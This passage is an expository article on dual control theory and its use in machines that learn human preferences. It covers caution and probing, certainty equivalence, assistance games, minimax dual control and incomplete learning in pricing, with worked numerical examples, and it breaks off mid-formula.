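# Dual control and learning what people want without harming them

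## Steering a system while learning it, when the system is a person

Control theory is the mathematics of choosing inputs, such as a voltage or a valve setting, so that a system produces the output somebody wants. In the textbook case, the engineer knows how the inputs affect the output. Dual control is the part of control theory that deals with systems where some of that relation is unknown, and the controller can learn it only by acting on the system and watching what happens. Every input therefore both moves the system and reveals something about it.

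A driver in an unfamiliar car faces an everyday version of this problem. The driver wants to arrive, but also needs to know how sharply the brakes grip. Ordinary driving will reveal some of this, but it may not show how the car behaves in an emergency stop until there is an emergency, so a sensible driver brakes firmly once on an empty stretch of road. The test takes a few seconds and jolts any passenger, but it may prevent a crash later.

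The mathematics began in Moscow. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, compared basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal controller of this kind. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal control algorithm in general form. Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described the method as a combination of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the plant to the required state. ("Plant" is the engineer's word for whatever is under control, be it a furnace or an aircraft.)

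The field's working vocabulary came a little later, in Jacobs and Patchell's *Caution and probing in stochastic control* (1972), which used "caution" and "probing" for terms that a control law may need when reducing uncertainty and exercising control interact. Probing means choosing an action partly for the information its result will give, like the firm braking on the empty road. Caution means acting less strongly because the effect of the action is uncertain, like leaving a longer gap to the car ahead until the driver knows the brakes. The two can conflict, because a stronger action often gives more information but carries more risk. When Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, gave each its own term in the cost of control, caution outweighed probing in six of the seven small problems they simulated. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*,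 distinguished "accidental" learning, which happens during ordinary control without any probing, from "deliberate" learning, and warned that too much probing raises the expected cost of the whole task.

A certainty-equivalent controller ignores its uncertainty and acts as if its current best estimate were the truth, like a driver who assumes that the new brakes are the same as the old ones. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, call this the simplest and most widely used policy for partially observed problems. It is optimal for problems with known linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, because the inputs there don't affect how uncertain the controller will be later, so probing has no benefit. Control theorists say that an action has a dual effect when it can change later uncertainty,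 and a certainty-equivalent controller will then generally miss useful information. The Bellman equation accounts for the value of that information by scoring an action by its immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows.

### Putting a person where the plant was

Now suppose the car is an automated taxi, and the unknown is whether its passenger prefers a smooth ride or an early arrival. The taxi can ask. It can also take a corner briskly and see whether the passenger reaches for the handle. Nearly every term from dual control has a counterpart here.

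| Control term | With a plant | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameter, θ | How strongly the brakes respond | What the person wants, or how they respond: the preference parameter |
| Input | A valve setting, a press on the pedal | A question, a suggestion, a trial |
| Output | A sensor reading | An answer, a choice, a reaction |
| Belief state | A probability distribution over the plant's unknown properties | A probability distribution over the preference parameter |
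| Probing | An input partly meant as a test | A question or trial partly meant to show what the person wants |
| Caution | A weaker input while the response is uncertain | A milder action while the preference is uncertain |

Applying Feldbaum's idea to people is a later interpretation, which the literature makes explicit for some hidden traits. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) treats a human driver's attention, choice of lane and willingness to cooperate as hidden states that an autonomous car infers while it drives.

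In the classical problem, the engineer writes down the goal, but when θ is what a person wants, the goal itself is unknown. This difference matters more than any row of the table. Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulated controller had no exact value for how strongly its input moved the system, but it had the exact cost function, so it could calculate after each step how well it had done. A taxi that has taken the fast road can measure the journey to the second but still cannot tell whether the trip went well. Hu and Fisac do not address this harder version. Their designer specifies the car's costs in advance, and the human's hidden state matters because it helps the car predict what the other driver will do.

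### Learning from a choice

If the machine cannot read the goal off a sensor, it has to infer it from behaviour. Bayesian updating is the standard way. The machine starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the person. It multiplies each probability by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new belief in θ = P(choice | θ) × old belief in θ ÷ the sum of the same product over every possible θ

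This requires a model of how people choose. The usual one, which Hu and Fisac credit to a 1959 book by R. D. Luce, assumes that people are "noisily rational". They usually pick what is better for them, sometimes do not, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a, θ)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(a′, θ)) over every option a′

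Here Q(a, θ) is the value of option a to a person with preference θ, and β is how consistently the person picks the better option. As β approaches zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows without limit the person always chooses one of the best options (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

In the taxi example, suppose the taxi starts with a 30% probability that the passenger cares most about a smooth ride and a 70% probability that they care most about arriving early. It offers a smooth slow road and a bumpy fast one. The road that suits the passenger is worth 2 to them, the other is worth 1, and β is 1. A passenger who cares most about smoothness then picks the smooth road with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and a passenger in a hurry picks it with probability 0.27. If the passenger picks the smooth road, the taxi multiplies each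 starting probability by the chance of that choice, which gives 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.219 for "smooth" and 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.189 for "early". The probability of "smooth" rises to 0.219 ÷ (0.219 + 0.189), or about 54%. A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise it to about 76%.

Two features of this calculation recur throughout the subject. The first is that the taxi's choice of question limits how much an answer can change its belief, which is the dual effect in a conversation. If the taxi had offered two roads that were equally smooth and equally fast, its belief would have stayed at 30% whichever one the passenger picked. The second is that the taxi's confidence depends on how consistent the designer assumes passengers are. If the designer had set β to 3, the same first answer alone would have raised the belief to 90%, and the extra confidence would have come entirely from that assumption.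 If passengers are less consistent than the designer assumes, the taxi will be more confident than it should be.

The difficulty remains even when the person is perfectly consistent, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show with a block-building task. A person has one of two target shapes in mind and takes turns with a robot placing blocks. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only right move for shape A, but one of two equally right moves for shape B. The robot assumes that the person plays as if alone, so a block to the side raises its belief in A from b to at most 2b ÷ (1 + b), however rational the person is. If its belief in A starts at 25%, it rises to at most 40%, and the robot goes on to build B. Whenever the starting belief is below one third, a person who wants A can do nothing on that turn to prevent this.

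The proposed remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chooses each move partly to inform it. A person who wanted B would have made the move that showed this clearly, so a sideways block is now evidence for A. The belief state therefore depends on a theory of what the person is doing when they act, which controlling a plant never requires.

### The assistance game

A standard model of this situation is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in a shared environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, a set of possible values of θ with a starting probability distribution over them, the shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for a state and a pair of actions, and a discount factor that makes later rewards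 count for less. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the assistance game to two earlier papers, where it appears as a "hidden-goal MDP" (2014) and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (2016). Rohin Shah, summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the *Alignment Newsletter*, presents it as the formal version of Russell's three principles for machines: the only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Shah also notes that the machine learns from the person while acting, so it has to trade exploration against exploitation. Although Shah doesn't use the name, this is Feldbaum's dual control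 problem with a second player who already knows the goal and may be willing to teach it to the machine.

For years the model looked too hard to use, because the machine must plan while holding a probability for every possible goal. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible values of θ or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the block-building game Minecraft, where the machine helps build a house it has not seen and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Their simulated human completed 71% of the house on average when working alone, using 200 block placements and removals. With the trained assistant, the pair completed 80% and the human needed 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high and the human broke a single block. The assistant treated that correction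 as evidence about the whole design and removed the rest of the extra row.

### What a person can do that a plant cannot

Unlike a furnace, a person can be made uncomfortable by a controller's experiments. If a taxi takes corners fast to learn what a passenger likes, a passenger who dislikes it has a worse ride. In the equations, that discomfort is one more penalty, which better rides later can outweigh, but the equations don't settle whether the machine may make that trade on somebody's behalf. Even where the stakes are low, people limit how much a machine can learn. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) tunes a controller by showing a person two behaviours and asking which is better. Each question requires a physical experiment with that person, so the number of questions is strictly limited. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*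 (2025), a review, describes robots that tilt a shared load slightly, within strict safety limits, to find out where their partner means to go.

People can also refuse. The passenger may ignore the question, get out, or press the stop button. The machine then misses the observation it was meant to get but gains another, since stopping the car also reveals something about θ.

A person can explain what they want, whereas the plant in a standard control problem only returns readings. A machine driving a passenger may learn more from hearing "I get carsick" than from observing the passenger through twenty corners. Words still need interpretation. In an example from Shah's summary, somebody who sends a machine out for coffee presumably believes that there is reasonably priced coffee nearby, so if there is none, the machine should come back and ask rather than travel hundreds of miles for a cup.

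People's preferences change, much as a plant's parameters can drift. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for this by letting the person's private preference differ from one round to the next. Change is more troubling when the machine's own questions and trials cause it, because measuring the preference then alters it.

### One problem under several names

Researchers have explicitly applied dual control to people's hidden states mainly in robotics, and Hu and Fisac's simulated cars are a clear example. Hu and Fisac also cite a 2017 application in healthcare. They describe what roboticists call "active information gathering" as conceptually very similar, and they classify earlier work on cars that probe human drivers as a form of dual control. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) takes a similar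 approach. Its robot does what a control theorist would call probing, steering the interaction towards situations in which people with different goals would make different next moves, so that a person's next move reveals their goal.

Research on learning preferences has mostly described this problem in other terms. The most common are exploration and exploitation, which *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) calls the "modern" language for Feldbaum's dual effect. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) is typical. Its algorithm learns a ranking of items from people's comparisons, mixing exploration with exploitation at first and then switching to exploitation alone. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, directly connected the control tradition to machine learning.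 Active inference is a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), it rediscovered certainty equivalence under a different name about fifty years after the control theorists.

The separation also shows in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a dominant method for training chat assistants, has people rate or compare a model's answers, fits a reward model that predicts those judgements, and trains the assistant to score well on it. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this gives the assistant no incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants, and that rewarding single highly rated replies discourages it from asking clarifying questions. They do not put this in terms of control, but a control theorist could fairly call such an assistant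 close to certainty-equivalent, since its training takes one estimate of what people like and optimises it as though it were correct.

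## How the best controller weighs learning against acting

A very small model shows what a controller loses by treating its best estimate as the truth. Wang and colleagues use it to study certainty equivalence because it has a dual effect and almost nothing else:

y = θu + e

Here u is the input, y is the response, e is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and θ is an unknown number that sets how strongly the input works. Suppose a phone assistant encourages someone to take up evening walks. Then u is how hard the assistant pushes, θ is how much the person welcomes the push, and y is the change in how much they walk. The noise covers everything else that affects their walking, such as the weather. The assistant's loss is the squared distance between the response and its target, which is 1.

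The assistant's belief state is a normal (Gaussian) distribution over θ, fully described by its mean m and variance P. Let m be 0.5 and P be 1. The best guess is then that the person mildly welcomes encouragement, but there is a 31% probability that θ is negative, in which case pushing makes the person walk less.

### What a push reveals

After a push u and a response y, Bayesian updating gives a new mean m′ and a new variance P′:

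P′ = P ÷ (1 + Pu²)

m′ = m + (y − mu) × Pu ÷ (1 + Pu²)

If the assistant pushes with strength 1, it expects a response of 0.5. If the response is 1.5, the surprise is 1, and the assistant raises its mean by half the surprise, from 0.5 to 1. The variance falls from 1 to 0.5.

The variance formula does not contain y, so the assistant can work out before it acts how much a push will reduce its uncertainty, though not whether the evidence will raise or lower its estimate. A push of 2 would cut the variance to 0.2, and a push of 0.4 would cut it only to 0.86. A push of 0 leaves both the mean and the variance unchanged, because a person's unprompted walking gives no information about how they respond to prompting.

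### The best push when there is no tomorrow

If the assistant acts only once, it has no use for information. Its expected squared error is

(mu − 1)² + Pu² + 1

The first term is how far the push would miss the target if θ equalled its mean. The second is the extra error from not knowing θ, and it grows with the square of the push. The last is the noise, which no push can remove.

A certainty-equivalent assistant takes θ to be 0.5 and pushes with strength 1 ÷ m = 2. The first term is then zero, but the second is 4, so the expected error is 5. Doing nothing gives an expected error of 2, so acting confidently on the best guess is much worse here than leaving the person alone.

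The push that minimises the whole expression is the cautious one:

u = m ÷ (m² + P)

With these numbers the cautious input is 0.4, and the expected error is 0.64 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.8. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture for engineers, Ritschel (2024) gives a general version of this formula, in which the cautious input is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by m² ÷ (m² + P). That fraction is one fifth here and approaches one as the variance P shrinks, so the two controllers' inputs converge.

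### Adding a tomorrow

With more than one period to go, today's push also determines what the assistant will know tomorrow. The Bellman equation accounts for this by treating the belief state as the thing under control. Write V(m, P) for the lowest expected total error from now on, and V_next for the same quantity one period later. Then

V(m, P) = the minimum over u of [ (mu − 1)² + Pu² + 1 + E[V_next(m′, P′)] ]

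The first three terms are the present cost. The last is the later cost, averaged over all the responses the person might give. The push affects this last term through m′ and P′, which is how the value of information enters. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, call a controller that plans this way "actively adaptive" and one that updates its estimates but never plans on learning more "passively adaptive".

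The equation is solved backwards from the end. In the last period the cautious push is best, and its expected error is 1 + P ÷ (m² + P). Putting that into the equation as V_next gives the cost of every possible first push. The average over responses has no simple formula, but it is easy to compute numerically:

| First push | Expected error now | Expected error next period | Total | Total if the next period counts ten times |
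|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.000 | 1.800 | 3.800 | 20.00 |
| 0.4 (cautious) | 1.800 | 1.749 | 3.549 | 19.29 |
| 0.51 | 1.815 | 1.721 | 3.536 | 19.02 |
| 1.27 | 2.746 | 1.519 | 4.265 | 17.94 |
| 2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.000 | 1.394 | 6.394 | 18.94 |

When one more period follows, the best first push is about 0.51. This is larger than the cautious push because the assistant is probing, but only about a quarter the size of the certainty-equivalent push. Probing lowers the total error by less than half a percent compared with being cautious in both periods.

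When the later period counts ten times as much, the best first push rises to about 1.27, and the total is 7% lower than with the cautious push. This weighting would apply if the assistant had to settle on one push after the first evening and keep it for ten more. The certainty-equivalent push now also beats the cautious one. The assistant that makes it doesn't plan to learn, but its overconfident push happens to be informative. This is the "accidental" learning that Tse described, so good long-run results from a certainty-equivalent system are weak evidence that it handles uncertainty well.

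The table also shows that a push of 1.27 makes the first evening worse for the person than if the assistant had left them alone, with an expected error of 2.75.

### When the best guess is good enough

Certainty equivalence fails in this example because θ multiplies the push. Suppose instead that the person's mood adds to the push, so that y = θ + u + e. The assistant can then subtract its own push from the response, which leaves θ + e. The variance falls to P ÷ (1 + P) whatever u is, so every push is equally informative, and the best choice is the certainty-equivalent one, u = 1 − m.

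The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem works the same way on a larger scale, since an input only shifts the estimate of the hidden state by a known amount. The optimal controller therefore uses the same formula as it would if the state were known, with the estimate in the state's place. Engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately, a result called separation.

A small change to the sensor can make how much the controller learns depend on its actions. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* gives a one-dimensional example in which the sensor's noise variance is 1 + x², so readings get worse as the state x moves away from zero. The next reading gives about 0.55 nats of information if the controller stays at 0, and about 0.17 if it moves to 2. The inputs still add to the state in the ordinary way, but some of them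 now move it to where readings are more accurate. Similarly, a person might answer questions carefully when relaxed and carelessly when rushed, so an assistant that rushes them also learns less from their answers.

Bar-Shalom and Tse turned this idea into a theorem in 1974. A control has no second-order dual effect if the covariance of the estimation error, which measures the controller's uncertainty, does not depend on past inputs. The theorem is that, for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect. This holds even when the sensors are nonlinear.

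The "if" half holds, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the "only if" half, which had stood for nearly fifty years. Bar-Shalom and Tse had assumed that certainty equivalence was optimal and argued that the cost of later uncertainty then could not depend on the input. If it did, the certainty-equivalent input would have to minimise that cost too. They ruled this out because the certainty-equivalent input changes with the weight on control effort, and the cost of later uncertainty does not. Derpich and Yüksel noticed that this argument fails when the estimate of the state is exactly zero, because the certainty-equivalent input is then zero whatever the weight.

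Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample has a state that starts at zero on average and a sensor that gives only the state's sign, and only at even steps. Any first push would move the state away from zero and make its sign easier to predict, so the reading would carry less information. Doing nothing at first is therefore best for both control and learning. The input has a dual effect, yet certainty equivalence remains optimal. Derpich and Yüksel replace the old condition with a weaker one, which requires the uncertainty to be independent of the inputs only for a restricted class of policies. They prove that the weaker condition still guarantees certainty equivalence in the same family of problems.

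In October 2026 Wang and colleagues approached the question from the Bellman equation. An input may change how uncertain the controller will be without changing what the controller expects to pay later, and only the payment matters for the decision. They therefore ask when the expected later cost, as a function J(m, P) of the belief state, is unaffected by the input. Under mild smoothness conditions, the answer is exactly when J satisfies

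∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod, with the variance P in place of time. Its solutions are the cost functions that equal the average, over the current belief, of the cost the controller would incur if it knew θ exactly. Uncertainty adds nothing to such a cost, so the controller has no reason to incur any extra cost to reduce it.

Their simplest example is J = m² + λP, where m is the mean, P is the variance and λ is the weight on uncertainty. Learning lowers the variance, but it also spreads out the possible values of the new mean, and on average m² rises by exactly as much as P falls. If λ is 1, the two changes cancel and certainty equivalence is optimal. If λ is larger, the best input is stronger than the certainty-equivalent one whenever the estimate is not zero. In another example, the later loss depends only on how far the variance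 exceeds some tolerance, so information has value only until the variance falls to that tolerance.

The condition concerns a single step of the Bellman equation, and Wang and colleagues do not show that it holds at every step of any particular problem. Their result also covers only costs that the certainty-equivalent input already minimises within one period, such as (u − θ)², where the aim is to match the input to θ. It does not cover the walking assistant, whose certainty-equivalent push is a bad choice even for a single evening. The idea behind the result still helps explain that example. An assistant that knew θ would incur a cost of only 1, from the noise. Uncertainty about θ adds P ÷ (m² + P), which is 0.8 at the start, and probing is an attempt to reduce this extra cost.

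### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

Even the two-period example needed numerical integration. With three periods, the later cost itself comes from a minimisation that has no formula, and the computer must store that cost for every belief state the assistant might reach. This is manageable for one unknown, because the belief state is two numbers. A Gaussian belief about ten related preferences takes 65 numbers (ten means and 55 variances and covariances), and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10^65 points. A non-Gaussian belief may take even more numbers.

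*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a version with many unknowns that runs forever, with later costs discounted. The problem goes back to work by Prescott in 1972. The paper replaces the Gaussian noise with a simpler random variable that has the same mean and variance. It then proves that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution among functions that grow no faster than quadratically, and that each round of the standard calculation shrinks the remaining error by at least the discount factor. Unlike earlier proofs, this one does not require limits on the size of the inputs and costs. It leaves open how close the solution is to that of the original Gaussian problem, and it does not remove the 10^65 points.

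Engineers therefore use approximations, which fall into two families. Explicit dual control keeps a simple one-period objective and adds a bonus for information. Implicit dual control approximates the Bellman equation without a separate bonus, and its solution includes probing when the expected benefit to later control outweighs the harm to current control.

### Adding a bonus for information

Ritschel lists several possible bonuses. One rewards the ratio of the old variance to the new one, which in the walking example is P ÷ P′ = 1 + Pu². If the assistant subtracts ρ times this ratio from its expected error, the best push becomes

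u = m ÷ (m² + (1 − ρ)P)

Raising the weight ρ from 0 to 1 raises the push from the cautious 0.4 to the certainty-equivalent 2. A weight of about 0.27 reproduces the best first push with one further period, and about 0.86 reproduces the best push when that period counts ten times. At 1.25 or above, the bonus outweighs the error and the formula gives no best push, because pushing harder always looks better.

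The method takes little computation, but someone has to choose how much weight to give the bonus. The right weight depends on how long the assistant will use what it learns, which the one-period objective leaves out. Other forms of bonus can also give the objective several local minima, as Ritschel warns, and a computer searching for the best input may stop at the wrong one.

*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) still uses this approach. It adds an exploration bonus to linear-quadratic control, so that the controller explores where it is uncertain while the design procedure stays as simple as the standard one. A cruder alternative adds random disturbances to the input, which generates data regardless of what the controller still needs to learn.

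Sometimes the objective already includes a bonus for learning. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) considers a controller that must steer a system to an unknown best operating point. The expected squared distance to that point is the sum of the squared distance to the controller's estimate of it and the uncertainty of that estimate. Minimising this sum makes the controller both approach the estimate and improve it, with no separate weight to tune. This problem is closer to preference learning than most control problems are, because the goal itself is unknown.

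### Approximating the later cost

Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1976 method belongs to the implicit family. For each candidate input, the computer predicts where the system would go next, plans a rough course from there to the end, and replaces the later cost with a quadratic approximation around that course. A formula can then minimise the approximate cost, allowing for the measurements the controller will have by then. This produces the method's separate caution and probing terms. The method was computationally demanding for its time. A 20-period problem with six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, then a large computer.

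Simulations by Bar-Shalom and Tse show when this effort helps and when it does not. They gave a controller two periods to steer a system whose response to the input was uncertain, and found the best first input by simulating each candidate 10,000 times. In their first case, the certainty-equivalent input was 2.53, with an average cost of 18.16, and the best input was 1.63, with an average cost of 17.23. Their own method gave 1.33, with an average cost of 17.35. A simpler controller that allowed for its present uncertainty but ignored later learning did slightly better, at 17.24.

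The fourth case was different because the prior mean of the unknown response was zero. The system was as likely to move one way as the other, so the certainty-equivalent controller and three more elaborate rivals all chose an input of zero. They learned nothing, and their cost was 24.10. The dual controller chose an input of 2.40, and its cost was 18.70, against an optimum of 17.60. Probing matters most in cases like this, where a controller doesn't know which way its actions will move the system. The cautious formula also fails to probe in the walking example, where a mean of zero gives a push of zero. An assistant that follows it never finds out whether the person would have welcomed encouragement, which is an extreme form of incomplete learning.

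A related method suits cases where the unknown is one of a few possibilities, such as whether a passenger wants a smooth ride or an early arrival. Wenk and Bar-Shalom describe it in a 1980 paper, reprinted in Bar-Shalom's *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985). They start with two candidate models. An informative input will probably move the controller's later belief close to one of two values, one for each model being true, so they plan for just two later beliefs instead of the full range. They break longer lists of models into pairs. In their simulations, the method did significantly better than two passive methods. Hu and Fisac's planner for cars extends the same principle to a branching tree of possible observations.

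### Preparing for the worst case

All these methods start from a probability distribution over θ. In recent work, Anders Rantzer drops the distribution and treats control as a game against an opponent who chooses the unknown parameters and the disturbances to do as much harm as possible. He then looks for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee.

*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) solves one such game exactly. The controller does not know how the system moves by itself, apart from an overall growth factor α, and it knows the effect of its input only up to a sign. The walking assistant, for example, would not know whether encouragement makes the person walk more or less. The controller tries to keep the total squared error below γ² times the total squared disturbance, and the smallest γ that any policy can guarantee is α + √(1 + α²). This result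 proved a conjecture Vinnicombe made in 2004 for systems with a single state variable.

The best policy computes a score for how strongly past data favour the leading hypothesis. If the score reaches a threshold, which grows with the square of the current error, the controller uses the certainty-equivalent input. Below the threshold, it randomises. The random input has the same mean square as the certainty-equivalent input, but its average is smaller, in proportion to the score. In one dimension, a controller halfway to the threshold could use the certainty-equivalent input with probability 75% and its opposite with probability 25%. With no evidence, it would choose each with probability 50%. Randomising protects the controller because an opponent who can predict its input can choose the sign that makes that input harmful.

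Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, extends the approach to a wider range of unknown input effects, though only for one input and for a system whose own motion is known. Rantzer argues that the input's effect is worth isolating because a controller cannot study it without acting. The policy again randomises while data are insufficient and then becomes certainty-equivalent. In a simulated unstable system that starts almost at rest in its unstable direction, the controller does nothing for three steps because exploration is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for a single step and quickly learns the unknown effect. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) derives exactly when experimenting becomes worthwhile for a continuous-time controller with a fixed amount of time left.

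These policies depend on neither the hand-set dial nor a prior that may be wrong, but they are harder to apply to people. The exact 2025 solution does not penalize the input itself, so a push in the wrong direction counts only for the error it causes. It also assumes the controller can measure that error perfectly at every step, which the taxi with an unknown passenger could not do.

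## How a learner that trusts its best guess stops learning

The walking assistant with an estimate of zero was stuck from the start, but a learner can also get stuck later, with plenty of data and no sign that anything is wrong. It takes the action that looks best on its current estimate and observes the result. If the result matches its prediction, it has no reason to change the estimate, so it takes the same action again. A wrong estimate can therefore persist if it happens to predict the right result for the one action it recommends. Economists call it incomplete learning when an estimate settles for good on a wrong or undecided value because the actions have stopped being informative.

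Much of the theory comes from research on pricing. When a shop sets a price, it tests whether the product is worth that much to a customer. It learns what customers want only through these offers, which it also hopes to profit from.

### A price that reveals nothing

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a very small example. A seller offers a product to one customer after another, at any price from 0.5 to 1.5, and each customer either buys it or does not. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which one. At price p, the probability of a sale is either

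1.4 − 0.9p (customers are sensitive to price), or

0.8 − 0.3p (customers are less sensitive).

Expected revenue per customer is the price times the probability of a sale. If customers are sensitive, the best price is 0.78 and brings in 0.544 on average. If they are less sensitive, the best price is 1.33 and brings in 0.533.

Let q be the seller's probability that customers are less sensitive. A seller who only wants the most revenue from the next customer will charge

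p = (1.4 − 0.6q) ÷ (1.8 − 1.2q)

This price is also the best one for the average of the two curves, weighted by q, so the seller is acting as if that average were the true curve.

When q is 2/3, the formula gives a price of exactly 1, at which both curves predict that half of customers will buy. Neither a sale nor a refusal is then evidence for one curve over the other, so q stays at 2/3 and the seller keeps charging 1. Revenue stays at 0.5 per customer forever, which is 8% below the best possible if customers are sensitive and 6% below if they are not. The seller can't detect the problem from the sales record, because half of customers buy, as expected.

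Starting at exactly 2/3 would be bad luck, but sellers who start elsewhere can drift there:

| Belief that customers are less sensitive | Price charged | Chance of a sale if sensitive | Chance of a sale if less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.917 | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 0.963 | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| 65% | 0.990 | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| 66.7% | 1.000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

As the belief approaches 2/3, the two predictions converge, so each customer reveals less about which one is right. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear demand curves the belief can never cross 2/3.

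That makes it easy to calculate how often the seller gets stuck. A Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, because otherwise it should change its mind now. A seller who starts at 50% and can only end at 0 or 2/3 therefore has a 75% chance of ending at 2/3 (since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5). If customers are less sensitive, the seller always gets stuck, because its belief cannot rise past 2/3 to reach 100%. If they are sensitive, it gets stuck half the time. In simulations with this starting belief, the seller's lost revenue over the first 500 customers was about what 27 customers would bring in at the ideal price, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number served.

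### Traps with more unknowns

The seller in this example has only two curves to choose between, but the problem can also arise with more candidates. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated a controller that had to bring the output of a linear system to a known target without knowing the system's intercept or slope. After each step it fitted a line to its data by least squares and chose the input that would hit the target if the line were right. The estimates converged to the true values. Lai and Robbins (1982) showed in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* that this does not always happen. For some values of the unknowns, there is a positive probability that the input settles at one end of its permitted range and stays there, although the correct input lies elsewhere.

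den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extended this argument to a seller who fits a straight demand line to past sales and charges the price that is best for the fitted line. They prove that the price has a positive probability of never converging to the best one. Their proof shows that the seller may charge the highest permitted price from the third period onwards. They concede that this may be very unlikely, and that a manager who saw it happen would simply raise the maximum. Their simulations point to a more common failure, in which the price settles somewhere inside the range and is still wrong.

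A seller who can fit any straight line to demand has infinitely many wrong estimates that its own sales data will confirm. Suppose the true share of customers who buy at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, but the seller believes it is 0.64 − 0.267p. The seller then charges 1.2, the best price under its mistaken curve, and expects 32% of customers to buy. The true share at that price is also 32%, so every sales report supports the mistaken curve, while revenue is 29% below what a price of 0.78 would earn. A similar mistaken curve exists for any other price at which some customers buy.

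den Boer and Zwart point out that such estimates are harmless in Anderson and Taylor's problem. There the learner knows the target, so an estimate that correctly predicts it will hit the target has in fact found the right input, even if both the slope and the intercept are wrong. The seller has no such check, because it doesn't know how much revenue the best price would bring. A machine learning somebody's preferences is usually in the seller's position. It can see that the person accepted what it offered, but not how much better they would have liked something else.

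These results don't show whether a wrong resting point attracts a learner or is merely a place where one could get stuck. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, answer this for the walking assistant's model, y = θx + noise, where x is the input. Their learner estimates θ by least squares and sets x to its estimate minus 1. An assistant using this rule would push harder the more receptive it thought the person was. If its estimate were exactly 1, it would stop pushing and so stop learning.

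Keskin and Zeevi set θ to 2.5, gave the noise a standard deviation of 3, started with an input of 1 and ran the system 2,000 times. The estimate converged to 1 in 20% of runs, and extending the runs from 10,000 to 30,000 periods made no difference. They then proved that for a broad class of control rules the probability of converging to the uninformative estimate is always positive. The estimate converges to the truth if the sum of the squared inputs, which measures how much information the learner has collected about θ, grows without limit, and to the wrong value if the sum stays finite. A few unlucky readings push the estimate towards 1, the inputs shrink, and later readings contain too little information to correct the mistake.

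### Making the actions informative again

The oldest remedy is forced exploration, which means trying actions other than the apparently best one in order to learn. Keskin and Zeevi trace it to a 1952 proposal by Robbins to experiment on a schedule fixed in advance. A common modern version, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the apparently best action the rest of the time.

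den Boer and Zwart propose a more economical rule, controlled variance pricing. The seller charges the price that looks best unless this would make its past prices too similar. After t customers, the variance of all the prices charged so far must be at least

c × t^(α−1)

where c is a positive constant and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the seller experiments. If the best-looking price would break this rule, the seller picks the best-looking price outside a "taboo interval" around the average past price. The interval extends on either side by

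√( c × [(t + 1)^α − t^α] × (t + 1) ÷ t )

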